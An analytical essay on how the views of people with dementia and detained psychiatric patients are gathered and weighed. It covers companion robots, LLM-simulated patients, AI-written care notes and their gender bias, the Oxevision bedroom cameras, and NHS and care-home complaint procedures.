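Zhao and colleagues asked people with dementia to rate the robot themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with dementia gave it 4.7 for attractiveness, 4.5 for interaction quality and 4.0 for usability. Carers gave 4.5 for whether they would recommend it, but only 3.7 for whether the person had seemed happy and more willing to communicate. The standard deviation of that last score was 1.5, so some carers must have given scores below 3. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the groups' scores does not measure disagreement.

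The study's eligibility criteria excluded many people. Participants had to have mild impairment or early dementia, enough English to communicate, personal photographs or other mementos, and a carer willing to take part. The survey therefore could not include a resident with no visitors and no photographs, who might have the most to gain from company or might find a talking robot a poor replacement for it.

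Two of the women who took part lost interest after a few exchanges. One was resistant and agitated before her session began, and it lasted five minutes. The published survey scores are averages, so they do not show what either woman thought of the robot.

The team also used AI models to measure engagement from what people said and from video of their faces. According to the video analysis, both women looked towards the robot or its tablet the whole time. The woman who lost interest without any reported agitation had a positive expression in 89% of the sampled frames, the highest figure among the 11 people with dementia. She may have been smiling out of politeness, or the model may have misread her face. A developer who trained the robot to produce smiles would have counted her session as a success, but only a third of her remarks were on topic. Zhao and colleagues sensibly recommend combining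 the speech and video measures.

Sadness is harder still to classify. The team's "bittersweet" label is meant for harmless sadness about the past, as distinct from distress or a wish to avoid the topic. In one woman's session, the model labelled 4 of 14 turns bittersweet. The researchers compared a sample of such labels with those of two trained human coders, who used the same definitions. Agreement between the model and the coders would show that they classify sadness alike, but not that the woman found her sadness harmless or wanted to see the next photograph.

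Zhao and colleagues suggest that future robots should estimate a person's willingness to continue, and back off or call a carer when it seems low. That would help people who cannot answer questions. But participants in this study had to be able to communicate, so the robot could also have asked "Shall we stop?" every few minutes and stopped when the answer was yes.

### Simulated people with dementia

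The simulator lets student carers practise on a language model without upsetting anyone, and it avoids the intrusion of recording real people while they wash or use the toilet. The researchers wrote a description of each stage of Alzheimer's disease from clinical sources and put it into the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The model produced a few sentences at a time, with gestures in brackets. The 14 experts played the carer in 18 sessions and rated 112 of the model's turns for realism, with averages of roughly 3.5 to 4 out of 5.

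Twelve of the experts had doctorates. Half reported no role in dementia care, only two were professional carers and one was a family carer. None of the raters took part as a person with dementia. High ratings are therefore useful evidence that the model behaved as these experts expected, but they are not reports from patients.

Using such a model in place of patients would be circular. Professionals describe how people with dementia behave, a developer puts the description into a prompt, and the language model turns it into first-person speech. Other professionals then judge whether the speech matches what they believe. If both groups share a mistake, speech that repeats it will get a high score, and the mistake may become more convincing because it sounds like a resident speaking.

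The faults that experts found illustrate this risk. They commented on 20 turns, and five of their comments were that the behaviour did not fit the chosen stage. This category covers patients who seem too impaired as well as those who seem too coherent or able. The proposed remedy is to tighten the stage descriptions and limit how much the simulated person plans or initiates. That may make the simulated patients more realistic on average, but some real people with late-stage dementia have lucid moments and make articulate complaints, and the adjusted simulator would produce fewer of these. A carer who trained on it might be less ready to believe an articulate complaint from a real person, which is the kind of discounting that Spencer warned about.

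Five comments were about simulated patients who agreed too easily. If a developer tested a bathing robot on such patients, it would seem to work well until it met a resident who said no. Gangaraju and colleagues propose making hesitation and refusal more likely in the moderate and late stages of dementia. This would give the robot some practice with refusals, but not with the reasons behind them. A real resident may refuse because the water is cold or because she wants a different carer, and the developer can learn the reason only from her.

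Generating more simulated patients neither corrects nor reveals a bias in the simulation. Suppose that 40% of real residents dislike a spoken reminder, but the description in the prompt leads the model to express dislike only 20% of the time. With 10,000 simulated residents, the developer would get an estimate of about 20%, half the true rate, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. With 20 real residents, between 4 and 12 would usually dislike the reminder, giving an estimate of 20% to 60%, which is much less precise but includes the true rate.

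Language models can misrepresent who patients are. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* had seven models write artificial patient records for 20 diseases and compared the share of men and women with the real one. Four of the models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 2, got the split significantly wrong for 18 of the 20 diseases. The exceptions were pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and prostate cancer, where sex is part of the condition. These were early models, and the test covered the make-up of the patient group rather than patients' opinions. Errors about patients' sex can be checked against hospital counts, but nobody has a comparable count of what people with severe dementia think about bathing robots, so errors about their opinions would be much harder to detect.

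Gangaraju and colleagues describe their study as an early test and warn that simulations can be stereotyped. They do not present the model's output as patients' views, but a developer who later used the simulator to choose between two products would be treating the output that way.

### Care notes that software writes

The Austrian tool came from a request by care workers. Hirschmanner, Grabler and colleagues report in *Prototype of a Care Documentation Support System Using Audio Recordings* that they held 13 workshops with staff and residents of two care homes to discuss uses for robots. Help with paperwork was a dominant topic among the staff. The researchers cite studies in which nurses spent between 25% and 41% of their working hours on documentation.

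They tested the first version in 2024 on staged scenes with a training manikin. A nurse in another room spoke as the resident through a loudspeaker in the manikin. Across the four scenes, care workers named 24 topics that belonged in the notes. The summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each covered 21 of them, and those from the best of three locally run models covered 20. In one scene the resident kept repeating questions, but none of the five models' summaries mentioned her poor short-term memory. In another, the resident refused medication, which is one of the clearest reports a resident can make, but only the two GPT models' summaries included it.

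The team then made 40 recordings of real care. Koeszegi found useful information in every summary, but also inaccurate or irrelevant content, including incorrect inferences. *From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) describes how staff in one home used an adapted version for 22 weeks. The care worker wore the microphone, so it picked up her voice clearly, while residents tended to speak softly against background noise. The software often could not tell the two apart. In eight reports examined closely, an average of 26.8% of the lines contained information about the care worker, and in 21.4% of the lines the software had mixed this up with information about the resident. If a care worker mentioned her own aching back, for example, the report could attribute it to the resident.

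The researchers gave the model a profile of the care worker so that it could recognise and leave out her details, and the share of lines containing them fell to 17.9%. The profile covered her family, her pet and signs that she was exhausted, so keeping her details out of someone else's notes meant collecting a lot of private information about her. Identifying speakers more accurately would be a more direct fix, perhaps with a second microphone near the resident if he or she agrees.

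The language model wrote one report without a transcript, because the computer had run out of memory while transcribing the audio. The report contained general statements that the resident had no complaints, no pain and no unmet needs. The care worker gave it 4 out of 5 for quality, judged 90% of it usable and wrote a notably positive comment. Nothing in the report was obviously wrong, because most residents on most days have nothing dramatic to report. But a resident who had spent that morning complaining about her hip would have a record of no pain, and a nurse on the next shift would have no reason to ask about it.

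Kletter and Koeszegi suspect that staff trusted the reports too readily. Many care workers were writing in a second language and may have hesitated to change polished sentences. Lack of time could also explain the light editing. The two care workers who rated the 17 reports considered 76% of the content usable on average, but neither could say whether the resident would have recognised the account. The tool's instructions call for seven points written from the care worker's perspective, so a resident's long explanation of why she hates the new dining room may be reduced to half a line about appetite.

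Such losses also have causes other than software. Park (2026) found that structured records leave out knowledge about a patient's circumstances, while informal channels scatter what patients say. A language model might preserve more of a conversation than a tick-box form, if somebody checks its summary against the conversation.

Software can also change a report according to who the resident is. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made male and female versions of each record by swapping gendered words, had language models summarise both, and compared the tone, words and themes of the summaries. Both versions contained the same facts about health and care, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model's response to gender.

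Summaries by Llama 3, a Meta model released in 2024, did not differ by gender on any measure. Google's Gemma, released the same year, produced the largest differences of the four models tested. It played down women's needs more often than men's, and its summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary, gives an example in which Gemma described a man's cognitive decline and risk of fractures objectively, but presented the same facts about a woman in softer terms, as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. A manager using these summaries to decide who needs more help could easily put the man first.

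The Austrian team used Gemma 3, a later model from the same family. Rickman's result does not show that Gemma 3 has the same fault, but the test is simple enough for a care provider to repeat before buying a tool. The test cannot find errors that affect men and women equally, such as leaving loneliness out of every summary. A tester could adapt it slightly to study discounted reports by writing "Mrs Hill says her hip hurts" in one version of a record and "Mrs Hill's daughter says her mother's hip hurts" in the other. If the pain appeared in the summary more often when the daughter reported it, the model would be giving less weight to the resident's own word.

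### Asking people with dementia directly

Only about half of the residents in the English care home trial completed self-reports, so an ordinary survey would miss many users of these systems. Talking Mats, the picture aids that the care home inspectors used, require less memory and speech than a survey does. The interviewer lays out a simple scale, such as symbols for "like", "unsure" and "don't like", and hands over one picture at a time. The person puts each picture under the symbol that fits. The pictures stay in view, so the person can review and change earlier answers.

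For an AI system, the pictures could show the tablet in the bedroom, the robot and the microphone on the nurse's uniform. The interviewer should also ask whether the finished layout looks right, since a card can land in the wrong place by accident. The method's main weakness is that someone other than the resident chooses the pictures. If no card shows the microphone, the resident has no easy way to object to it. Offering a few blank cards and asking what is missing would reduce this problem.

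Asking during use puts less strain on memory. A resident may not remember on Friday what she thought of a reminder on Monday, but she can answer "Was that helpful?" while the reminder is still on the screen. Remindful's tablets can already show a follow-up question, so its makers could add one after any answer, not only after Done. They would need to keep such questions rare, because the second man already found the reminders oppressive.

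Some people say yes to most questions, perhaps to be agreeable or because they have not understood. Also asking the opposite question helps to detect this. A resident who says yes to both "Should the robot come back?" and "Should the robot stay away?" has not given a usable answer, though the first answer alone would have been counted as satisfaction. The interviewer can then try pictures or come back later.

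Repeating a question on different days can also make answers more dependable. If a resident's answer reflects her real preference 70% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers will be right about 78% of the time and the majority of five about 84%. Repetition does not help if she always says yes to please the same nurse. The interviewer should not treat every change as a mistake, because she may like the robot in the morning and find it tiring by late afternoon, which is useful to know when scheduling its visits.

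Paid advisers with dementia can catch problems before a developer has settled on the questions or the buttons. An adviser might have pointed out that Remindful needs a button for "I already did this, stop asking." Advisers should be paid because their work is skilled and unpaid roles favour people with money and spare time. But they cannot speak for everyone. Someone who can attend project meetings probably has milder dementia than many care home residents, so a developer would still need to visit the residents.

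All of this takes staff time. Speaking Memories sessions lasted about 18 minutes on average with a researcher and a carer present, so each participant took up 36 minutes of other people's time, not counting preparing the photographs or running the survey. A shorter check, such as a ten-minute monthly conversation with each resident, would take a little under seven hours a month in a home with 40 residents.

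Documentation software could free some of the time needed for these conversations. A nurse who spends 25% to 41% of a 37.5-hour week on records spends about 9 to 15 hours on them. Saving a tenth of that would free roughly 56 to 92 minutes a week, enough for five to nine conversations. The manager would have to reserve the time, since staff on a busy ward will otherwise use it for something else. One question could be whether yesterday's note is true. The nurse would read it aloud, one line at a time, and the resident could nod, shake her head or point to where it hurts.

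## Psychiatric patients and the Oxevision bedroom monitoring system

On a psychiatric ward, the people who ask a patient for feedback may also decide when she can go home. The Mental Health Act allows hospitals in England to detain people and treat them against their will. Many of these hospitals have installed Oxevision, a camera system that monitors patients in their bedrooms. Researchers, hospital managers and its manufacturer have reported what patients think of it.

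LIO, formerly Oxehealth, makes Oxevision. A unit high on the bedroom wall contains an infrared camera, which works in the dark. Software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the video and tracks where the patient is in the room. It sends alerts to a screen in the nurses' station or to a tablet, for example when someone gets out of bed or spends a long time in the bathroom. Staff can watch the video for up to 15 seconds when they take a reading or respond to an alert, but the picture is blurred after an alert.

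The 15-second limit applies to staff, but the camera films patients around the clock, according to *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026). In October 2025, LIO's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. A barrister asked her whether filming someone 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, and she replied, "Possibly, yes," according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

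Oxford Health, one of the NHS trusts that run public hospitals, tried the system in six rooms in 2017. Williamson reports that by June 2026 about 40% of trusts were using it in their mental health inpatient services, including some children's wards. Hits Radio reports that half of England's mental health trusts have used it at some point.

Patients have called the cameras "creepy". Stop Oxevision, a campaign group led by people who have been psychiatric patients, asks whether someone acutely unwell can freely agree to be on camera, what happens to those who refuse, and whether hospitals will use the cameras to cut staff. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, accepts in its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* that a camera might sometimes restrict a patient less than constant observation by staff, if the patient has given informed consent,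 but it objects to installing one in every bedroom. Sophina Mariette writes in *Surveillance is not ‘safety’* that she felt "unsafe, uncared for, scared and alone" on a ward with this technology.

Gooding and colleagues (2026) interviewed patients, clinicians and vendors about video monitoring, and some participants regarded privacy and dignity as non-negotiable. People who object to weighing privacy against safety at all cannot say so in a questionnaire that asks whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

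### Fewer checks at night

Staff on psychiatric wards check on patients through the night because some are at risk of suicide or of falling ill unnoticed. At Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, they look through the bedroom window every 15 minutes. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with patients there who complained about the noise and the lights. "They shine it in your eyes so you wake up," one man said. Researchers have linked poor sleep to aggression and suicide risk, so a camera that lets a nurse confirm from the office that a sleeping patient is breathing could do a lot of good. The camera also helps when a patient is too aggressive for anyone to go in and take a pulse.

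But patients only sleep better if staff look in less often, and at Broadmoor the checks continued alongside the camera. Most patients preferred the camera to the checks and couldn't see why they had to have both. Most staff wanted to keep the checks, partly because the system sometimes failed to get a reading even from someone lying still.

The staff have good reasons to be cautious. One patient at Broadmoor had died in a room with Oxevision, and another patient thought he had been in a blind spot. Elise Sebastian died on a ward in Essex, and her family's lawyer told Hits Radio that staff had muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. Replacing checks with the camera lets patients sleep, but it also makes the ward depend more on someone answering every alert.

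LIO told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 other self-harm events on wards in Essex. Some of those alerts may well have saved lives. The totals do not show how often staff would have found the patient at the next check, or how many incidents the system missed, so they are not enough to tell whether the cameras make a ward safer.

### Who paid for the evidence

Comparing wards with and without the system would be more informative than counting alerts. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, 2024) looked for such evidence on all kinds of surveillance in psychiatric hospitals and found 32 studies, nine of them about Oxevision. Eight of the nine had conflicts of interest. The company had paid for the research, helped carry it out or employed an author, and in one case it wrote the report itself.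 Of the other 23 studies, on technologies such as CCTV and body-worn cameras, only one declared a conflict.

Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues also rated the methods of the eight Oxevision studies with conflicts of interest as low quality, and those of the ninth, Dewa and colleagues' interviews at Broadmoor, as high quality. Company funding does not make a result false, and early trials have to be funded somehow, but the low ratings are a separate reason to doubt the eight studies.

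One of the eight compared two wards in Coventry that had Oxevision with two that did not, and reported a 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. Self-harm fell by 22% on the monitored wards. The rest of the 44% came from a rise on the comparison wards, which may have been unrelated to the cameras. A few very unwell patients can change a single ward's figures. A cost study that used the 44% result gave a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 100% for it.

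Estimates of savings are also uncertain. A model of psychiatric intensive care wards put the gross saving at about £1,198 per patient, before the £319 cost of the system. About two-thirds of that saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. The model assumed a 7% fall in those hours, with a lower limit of −41%, so the hours might have risen. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues also question how a system meant to add to normal care, not replace it, can save so much money. The model includes the cost of staff time, tranquillisers and emergency treatment, but not patients' distress at being on camera.

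Some of the studies barely consulted patients. On a men's intensive care ward, researchers interviewed four members of staff and surveyed eight. The company's 2022 report included more than 75 patients on 13 wards, but it left out anyone who answered "no opinion", which left between 60 and 78 patients for each statement. If 48 of 60 patients agreed with a statement and another 18 had no opinion, the report could give a figure of 80%, although only 62% of all 78 patients agreed. Patients on a locked ward may answer "no opinion" because an honest answer seems risky.

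The Coventry study gives a better indication of what patients wanted, because staff there were supposed to leave the camera off if a patient did not consent. The consent rate was 67% on the women's ward and 76% on the men's. These rates may overstate patients' willingness, because a carer or the ward's psychiatrist could consent for a patient who lacked the capacity to decide, and it is unclear whether the figures account for people who later changed their minds.

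### Twelve patients at Broadmoor

Dewa and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff. Two paid patient advisers helped write the interview questions and interpret the answers. The company did not fund the study, although some of the researchers worked for the NHS trust that runs the hospital. Dewa and colleagues concluded that most staff and patients considered the system acceptable, with some concern about intrusion.

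Patients' accounts of what they did suggest more than some concern. Men slept under the covers, undressed in the bathroom and masturbated in the shower to avoid the camera. One had assumed that staff could not see him, then realised that they might have watched him pray. Another man said of the camera that "it don't bother me", which is all a thumbs-up button would have recorded, but he also said that he always got changed in the bathroom and was conscious of being in view.

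Most patients said they had no choice about how staff watched them, and felt that nothing they said would get the camera removed. Dewa and colleagues report this under the heading "Acceptance". Some of the men had stopped noticing the camera, and a few felt safer with it. One wanted a sensor in the bathroom in case he fell ill there. For others, "resignation" would be more accurate. If a man would refuse the camera given the choice, the fact that he has got used to it is not evidence that he approves of it.

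All 12 patients were also mistaken about some part of how the system worked. One thought it had "something to do with lasers". Patients said nobody had explained it properly or consistently. Dewa and colleagues recommend better education, which they expect to make the system more acceptable. It could also make the system less acceptable, for example to a man who is comfortable only because he thinks nobody can see him.

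The sample probably missed some of the strongest objections. Patients had to speak fluent English, have the capacity to consent and pose little risk to an interviewer. On average they had been at Broadmoor for nearly three years, ten of the 12 were on rehabilitation wards, and none was on an admissions ward. The patients who complained tended to have spent less time in the hospital, and both staff and patients said that anxiety about the camera was worst on arrival. If newly admitted patients object most and are least likely to be interviewed, the interviews systematically understate patients' objections.

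Porter and Edwards, who had both used mental health services, criticised the study in *Surveillance is not safety*. They welcomed its attention to patients' views but argued that it left out important facts about the system's safety and legality. They also said that it recommended a trial of replacing in-person checks with the camera. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues replied in May 2026, in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, that they had only suggested a pilot comparing Oxevision with and without the checks. That is a fair correction, although some patients in such a pilot would have the camera and no checks, which is what the critics feared.

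The two sides also disagreed about a remark by staff, who said they reassured patients that the camera was not recording all the time. The critics thought that repeating this misrepresented the system. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had to report what people told them. That is true, but the critics have the better argument. If the camera films around the clock, readers needed to know that the reassurance was misleading, since it may have affected how patients felt about the camera.

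Dewa and colleagues also rejected the charge that they had not sought ethical approval. They said they had followed official guidance, which classed the work as an evaluation of an existing service rather than research. They added that the interviews had not covered legal questions. Neither reply changes the main result that 12 long-stay patients had mixed feelings about a camera they did not believe they could refuse.

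### What happens when a patient objects

Patients in other hospitals have more say, depending on which trust runs the ward. NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to trusts about camera systems in September 2023 and issued principles for digital technology on mental health wards in 2025. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust (2025) has since compared its Oxevision pilot, which included an older people's ward, with these principles. The CQC's *Brief guide* to contactless monitoring lists the regulations on consent and dignity among those that could apply. But LIO leaves each trust to write its own policy, as NSUN noted after the company gave evidence to the inquiry.

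In 2026 the Lampard Inquiry asked several trusts how they used the system. The table combines their answers, taken from the inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*, with the current policy in Essex. Seclusion means isolating a patient from the rest of the ward, and a place of safety is somewhere the police take a person for a mental health assessment.

| Trust | Where it has used Oxevision | What happens if a patient does not want it |
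|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | The camera stays off, but staff can override a patient who lacks capacity if they think it is in the patient's best interests |
| North East London | Bedrooms until a review in 2025; still in seclusion rooms and places of safety | The camera is on by default in the rooms that still have it |
| East London | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Clinicians discuss the objection, and the patient cannot opt out unless they agree |
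| South London and Maudsley | A seclusion room and a unit for a single patient, both until 2022 | Staff did not ask for consent in either place, though patients in the seclusion room could object |
| Essex | Bedrooms | Since 2026, the camera stays off unless the patient gives informed consent |

The North East London trust at first told patients about the camera but did not ask for their consent. The clinical team would turn it off for a patient who objected "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023 the trust's policy was to leave bedroom cameras off unless a patient agreed. Its own review in July 2025 found little evidence that consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, and recommended ending the use of Oxevision in bedrooms. An opt-in rule is an improvement, but a patient may sign a consent form without feeling able to refuse. The trust later decided to keep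 the cameras in seclusion rooms and places of safety, where patients have the least freedom to refuse.

Oxford Health, by contrast, found in a 2024 analysis that feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, and it extended the system to more wards. But the analysis was limited in scope and hampered by the loss of some of the trust's computer systems. The inquiry's summary omits how many patients gave feedback and whether any of them had refused the camera.

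Leaving out patients who refuse the system could greatly inflate its approval rate. Suppose 67 of 100 patients consent, as on the women's ward in Coventry, and 54 of them like the system. A survey of only the patients with working cameras would find 81% approval. If the 33 who refused all dislike it, approval among all 100 patients is 54%.

East London's position is easier to defend than it may look in the table. The trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion, where patients are often too distressed to discuss consent and a delay in monitoring could be dangerous. That is a good reason to switch the camera on before asking in an emergency, but a weaker reason for having no standard way to ask once the patient is calmer. When someone raises a concern, the trust's procedure is to record it, discuss it among clinicians and give the patient information about the system. Information can correct a misunderstanding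 about the camera, but it does not help a patient who understands it and still wants it off.

South London and Maudsley used the cameras for three years in every part of a unit that housed one woman, known as Patient A. Staff decided this was in her best interests and did not seek her consent. The trust told the inquiry it had identified no issues with its use of the system. Without an account from Patient A, that statement means only that the trust knew of no problems.

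### Miss B's complaint

In Essex, a patient known as Miss B took her complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who reviews unresolved complaints about the NHS. The ombudsman partly upheld it in spring 2026. According to Williamson, the Essex trust had not sought Miss B's consent, had told her too little about the system, had not turned the camera off when she asked and had kept poor records of how staff used it. The ombudsman found that Oxevision had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear" and told the trust to pay her £925.

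Miss B's experience does not seem to have been isolated. The trust admitted to the inquiry that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent", according to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026). If silence counts as consent, staff can't tell a patient who is afraid to object from one who is happy with the camera. A review of consent that the trust commissioned in 2025 had already offered only "limited assurance".

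After the ombudsman's decision, the trust carried out a rapid review and considered pausing the system. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) describes how the trust chose to keep the cameras and switch them on only for patients who give informed consent. Miss B's complaint therefore changed the rule for other patients, which her request to ward staff had not done. But she had to be well enough and persistent enough to take it to an outside body.

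On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the cameras on psychiatric wards across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that the chair, Baroness Lampard, had said she would make early recommendations if she found issues that might put patients at urgent risk. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is separately investigating the company.

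### Interpreting a yes or a no

Staff may discount a patient's objection to Oxevision because it resembles a symptom. Five of the 12 patients at Broadmoor had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, which can make people believe that someone is watching them, and in a room with Oxevision someone may well be. Clinicians once mistook J.N.'s fear about her husband for a delusion, and staff could just as easily misjudge a patient's well-founded fear of a hidden observer.

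A fear can also be part of an illness and still be a sound reason to turn off the camera. Sophie Alderman, 27, took her own life in an Essex hospital in 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother told the inquiry that the monitoring had contributed to Alderman's paranoia. She says that Alderman's illness made her deeply uncomfortable with cameras, and that there is no clear record that Alderman had understood or consented to this one. Staff should have been more careful about using a camera because her fear came partly from her illness, whatever they thought of her reasoning.

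Patients often raise realistic and unrealistic worries together. Before one hospital put Oxevision in a seclusion room, researchers held a focus group with 12 patients. One feared that the camera would give off harmful rays, another that it would control them, and a third that staff would spend less time with people in seclusion. The third worry is reasonable, and bereaved families have since raised much the same concern with the inquiry. A busy manager who reads the three comments together might dismiss them all.

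Some patients object without words. New arrivals at Broadmoor sometimes covered the lens with wet tissue, which Dewa and colleagues describe as disruption caused by misunderstanding. That may be true in some cases, but a patient who covers a camera may also understand exactly what it does. If so, on Spencer's account of gestures as testimony, the patient is telling staff that he does not want to be filmed. A hospital that records the tissue only as tampering with equipment leaves his objection out of the record.

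A detained patient's agreement is also unreliable, because she may want leave, a change of medication or an earlier discharge, and may worry that complaining about the camera will count against her. One patient told Novara Media that staff treated her as unreasonably difficult when the camera distressed her. Dewa and colleagues acknowledge that the power imbalance may have led people to hold back in their interviews.

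Pressure can greatly distort a survey. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are content with the camera and say so, while the other 50 dislike it. If objecting feels safe, perhaps five of those who dislike it will still say yes to be agreeable. Then 55 patients say yes, and 91% of them mean it. If objecting feels risky, perhaps 35 of those who dislike it will say yes. Approval rises to 85%, but only 59% of those who say yes mean it. The 15 who say no all dislike the camera.

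Pressure therefore makes a patient's agreement weaker evidence than a refusal, which remains strong evidence. Some refusals will also mislead, for instance if a patient is so angry about being in hospital that he objects to everything in the room. But a hospital that accepts agreement at face value and looks for a psychiatric explanation of every objection is putting more trust in the less dependable answer.

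Trusts could get better answers if someone outside the clinical team asked the questions. Former patients would be good interviewers, although security rules prevented the patient advisers at Broadmoor from interviewing. A trust could also ask people again after discharge, when they have less to fear, though it would lose touch with some of them. Essex could publish how many patients turn the camera on now that it is off by default, and how many later turn it off. On the ward, staff could record an objection in the patient's own words and put their clinical interpretation in a separate part of the notes. Someone reviewing the system could then read "I don't want to be filmed in bed" without first reading that the patient is paranoid.

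## Complaints in care services and complaints about AI

Miss B's complaint changed the rules for other patients in Essex, but few people who receive poor care complain formally. Healthwatch England, the national body that represents users of health and social care, commissioned a YouGov poll for *A pain to complain* (2025). Of the 2,650 adults polled, all of whom had experienced poor NHS care in the previous year, 56% had taken no action and only 9% had made a formal complaint. A poll like this is unlikely to reach people with advanced dementia or patients on locked wards, who may complain even less often.

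Among people who did not complain, 34% believed the NHS would not use their complaint to improve services, 33% did not expect an effective response, and 30% thought the NHS would not see the matter as serious enough. One in five feared that complaining would affect their treatment, according to Healthwatch Coventry's *NHS complaints system lets people down, new research warns* (2025). These doubts had some basis, since 56% of the people who complained formally were unhappy with both the process and the outcome.

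People also overestimate how readily they would complain. ICM Research's *Fear of raising concerns about care* (2013) found that 82% of those who had never complained said they would if they received poor care. The two surveys questioned different people 11 years apart, but that can't explain the whole gap between 82% and 9%. ICM Research also found that people who had received social care were more likely than respondents overall to have voiced a concern (19% against 8%), but no more likely to have complained officially. Many concerns are apparently only mentioned to a carer.

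Such remarks do not appear in the official NHS statistics because *Data on written complaints in the NHS, 2024-25* leaves out anything a patient says aloud. It also includes complaints that other people made on a patient's behalf, so its total, a record 256,777 according to Healthwatch England's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025), does not show how many patients complained for themselves.

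### From the provider to the ombudsman

Someone with a complaint about a care home in England normally takes it first to the home, or to the council if the council arranged the care. Leicestershire County Council's *Adult Social Care Statutory Complaints and Compliments Annual Report 2025* sets out a typical council procedure. A service manager has up to 40 working days to answer, and a senior manager has 20 more to review the answer, within an overall limit of 65 working days. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. NHS complaints go to the Public Service Ombudsman, which heard Miss B's case and was called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman until 2026.

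Finding the right place to complain can be hard. In a review about a decade ago, Healthwatch England counted more than 70 kinds of organisation that handle complaints. Only 14% of complainants said anyone had told them clearly what to expect, and only one in five had to complain just once.

The procedure also favours people who can write. In August 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman published *Ombudsman warns public services’ communications are falling short for people with disabilities*, which describes the case of Elliott, who has dyslexia and ADHD. He asked the tax authority, HMRC, to review its refusal of a grant, and explained that he could give evidence of his disability by phone but not in writing. HMRC agreed to call him but never did, although he contacted it many times over the next 14 months. It turned him down without hearing his evidence, and he lost £5,600.

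A complainant then has to wait and keep following up. In Leicestershire, 45% of reviews in 2025–26 took longer than the rules allow. According to the Public Service Ombudsman's *Making a complaint* page, waits can be up to eight months. By then, a resident with dementia may have died or forgotten what she complained about.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ideal Carehomes (Number One) Limited (24 019 815)* (2026) shows how much work Mrs B put into a complaint about her mother's care home. Her mother, Mrs C, had dementia and died before the ombudsman decided the complaint. Mrs B obtained records from her mother's GP, a hospital and the ambulance service. She also took a photograph that showed two cuts on her mother's arm, while the home's photograph showed one. In January 2025 the home gave Mrs C notice to leave. Mrs B suspected that her complaints had influenced the home's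 decision, and the ombudsman raised concerns about the procedure the home had followed.

The law forbids care providers to discriminate against people who complain, including those who complain for someone else. That protection is of limited comfort to a resident who depends on the home's staff for her meals, especially as the home can usually give another reason for asking her to leave.

Mrs B was not right about everything. She doubted the home's account of a fall because she believed her mother, Mrs C, could no longer stand or walk, but the home's notes from the time showed that Mrs C still sometimes tried. Relatives who visit often can notice things that staff miss, but they don't see what happens between visits.

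### Mrs Y's account of her injured arm

Mrs Y spent about five weeks at Tallington Care Home in 2021 after a hospital stay. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Country Court Care Homes 3 OpCo Limited (21 005 089)* (2022) records that one of her daughters, Ms Q, noticed an abrasion on Mrs Y's arm. Ms Q asked if she had knocked it or fallen, and Mrs Y said no. Ms Q then asked whether it was a lady or a man. Mrs Y said yes, and pointed to the shower room and corridor.

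Her answer, "yes", is hard to interpret because it leaves unclear whether she meant a lady or a man. She may have meant that another person had caused the injury, but Ms Q's question had already suggested that. Mrs Y also bruised easily and tended to scratch her arms, according to her care plan. Someone could have asked her again later, using pictures of the rooms and separate questions about who was there and whether it was an accident.

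Instead, two deputies spoke to Ms Q about how the family's concerns made staff feel, and she phoned her sister, Mrs X, in tears. When Mrs X visited later that day, she had a similar meeting in a small office with three managers, who she says "stood over" her. The home said the deputies joined because they heard her shouting, which she disputed.

Mrs X complained to the company's head office in June 2021, and the ombudsman reached a decision a year later. It found that staff should have recorded the marks on Mrs Y's arm, and accepted that the meeting had felt intimidating. It also criticised the company's investigation, which had accepted some of the staff's statements without question and not compared Mrs Y's care with her care plan. The plan called for staff to check her continence pad every two hours, or about eight times a day, but on four days they had recorded only one or two checks.

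The decision's description of events includes Mrs Y's account of her arm, but the findings do not discuss it, and the ombudsman lists no interview with her. Her answer was too ambiguous to support a finding about the cause on its own. But it was the only account from the person who was certainly there, and the ombudsman does not explain how much weight it received.

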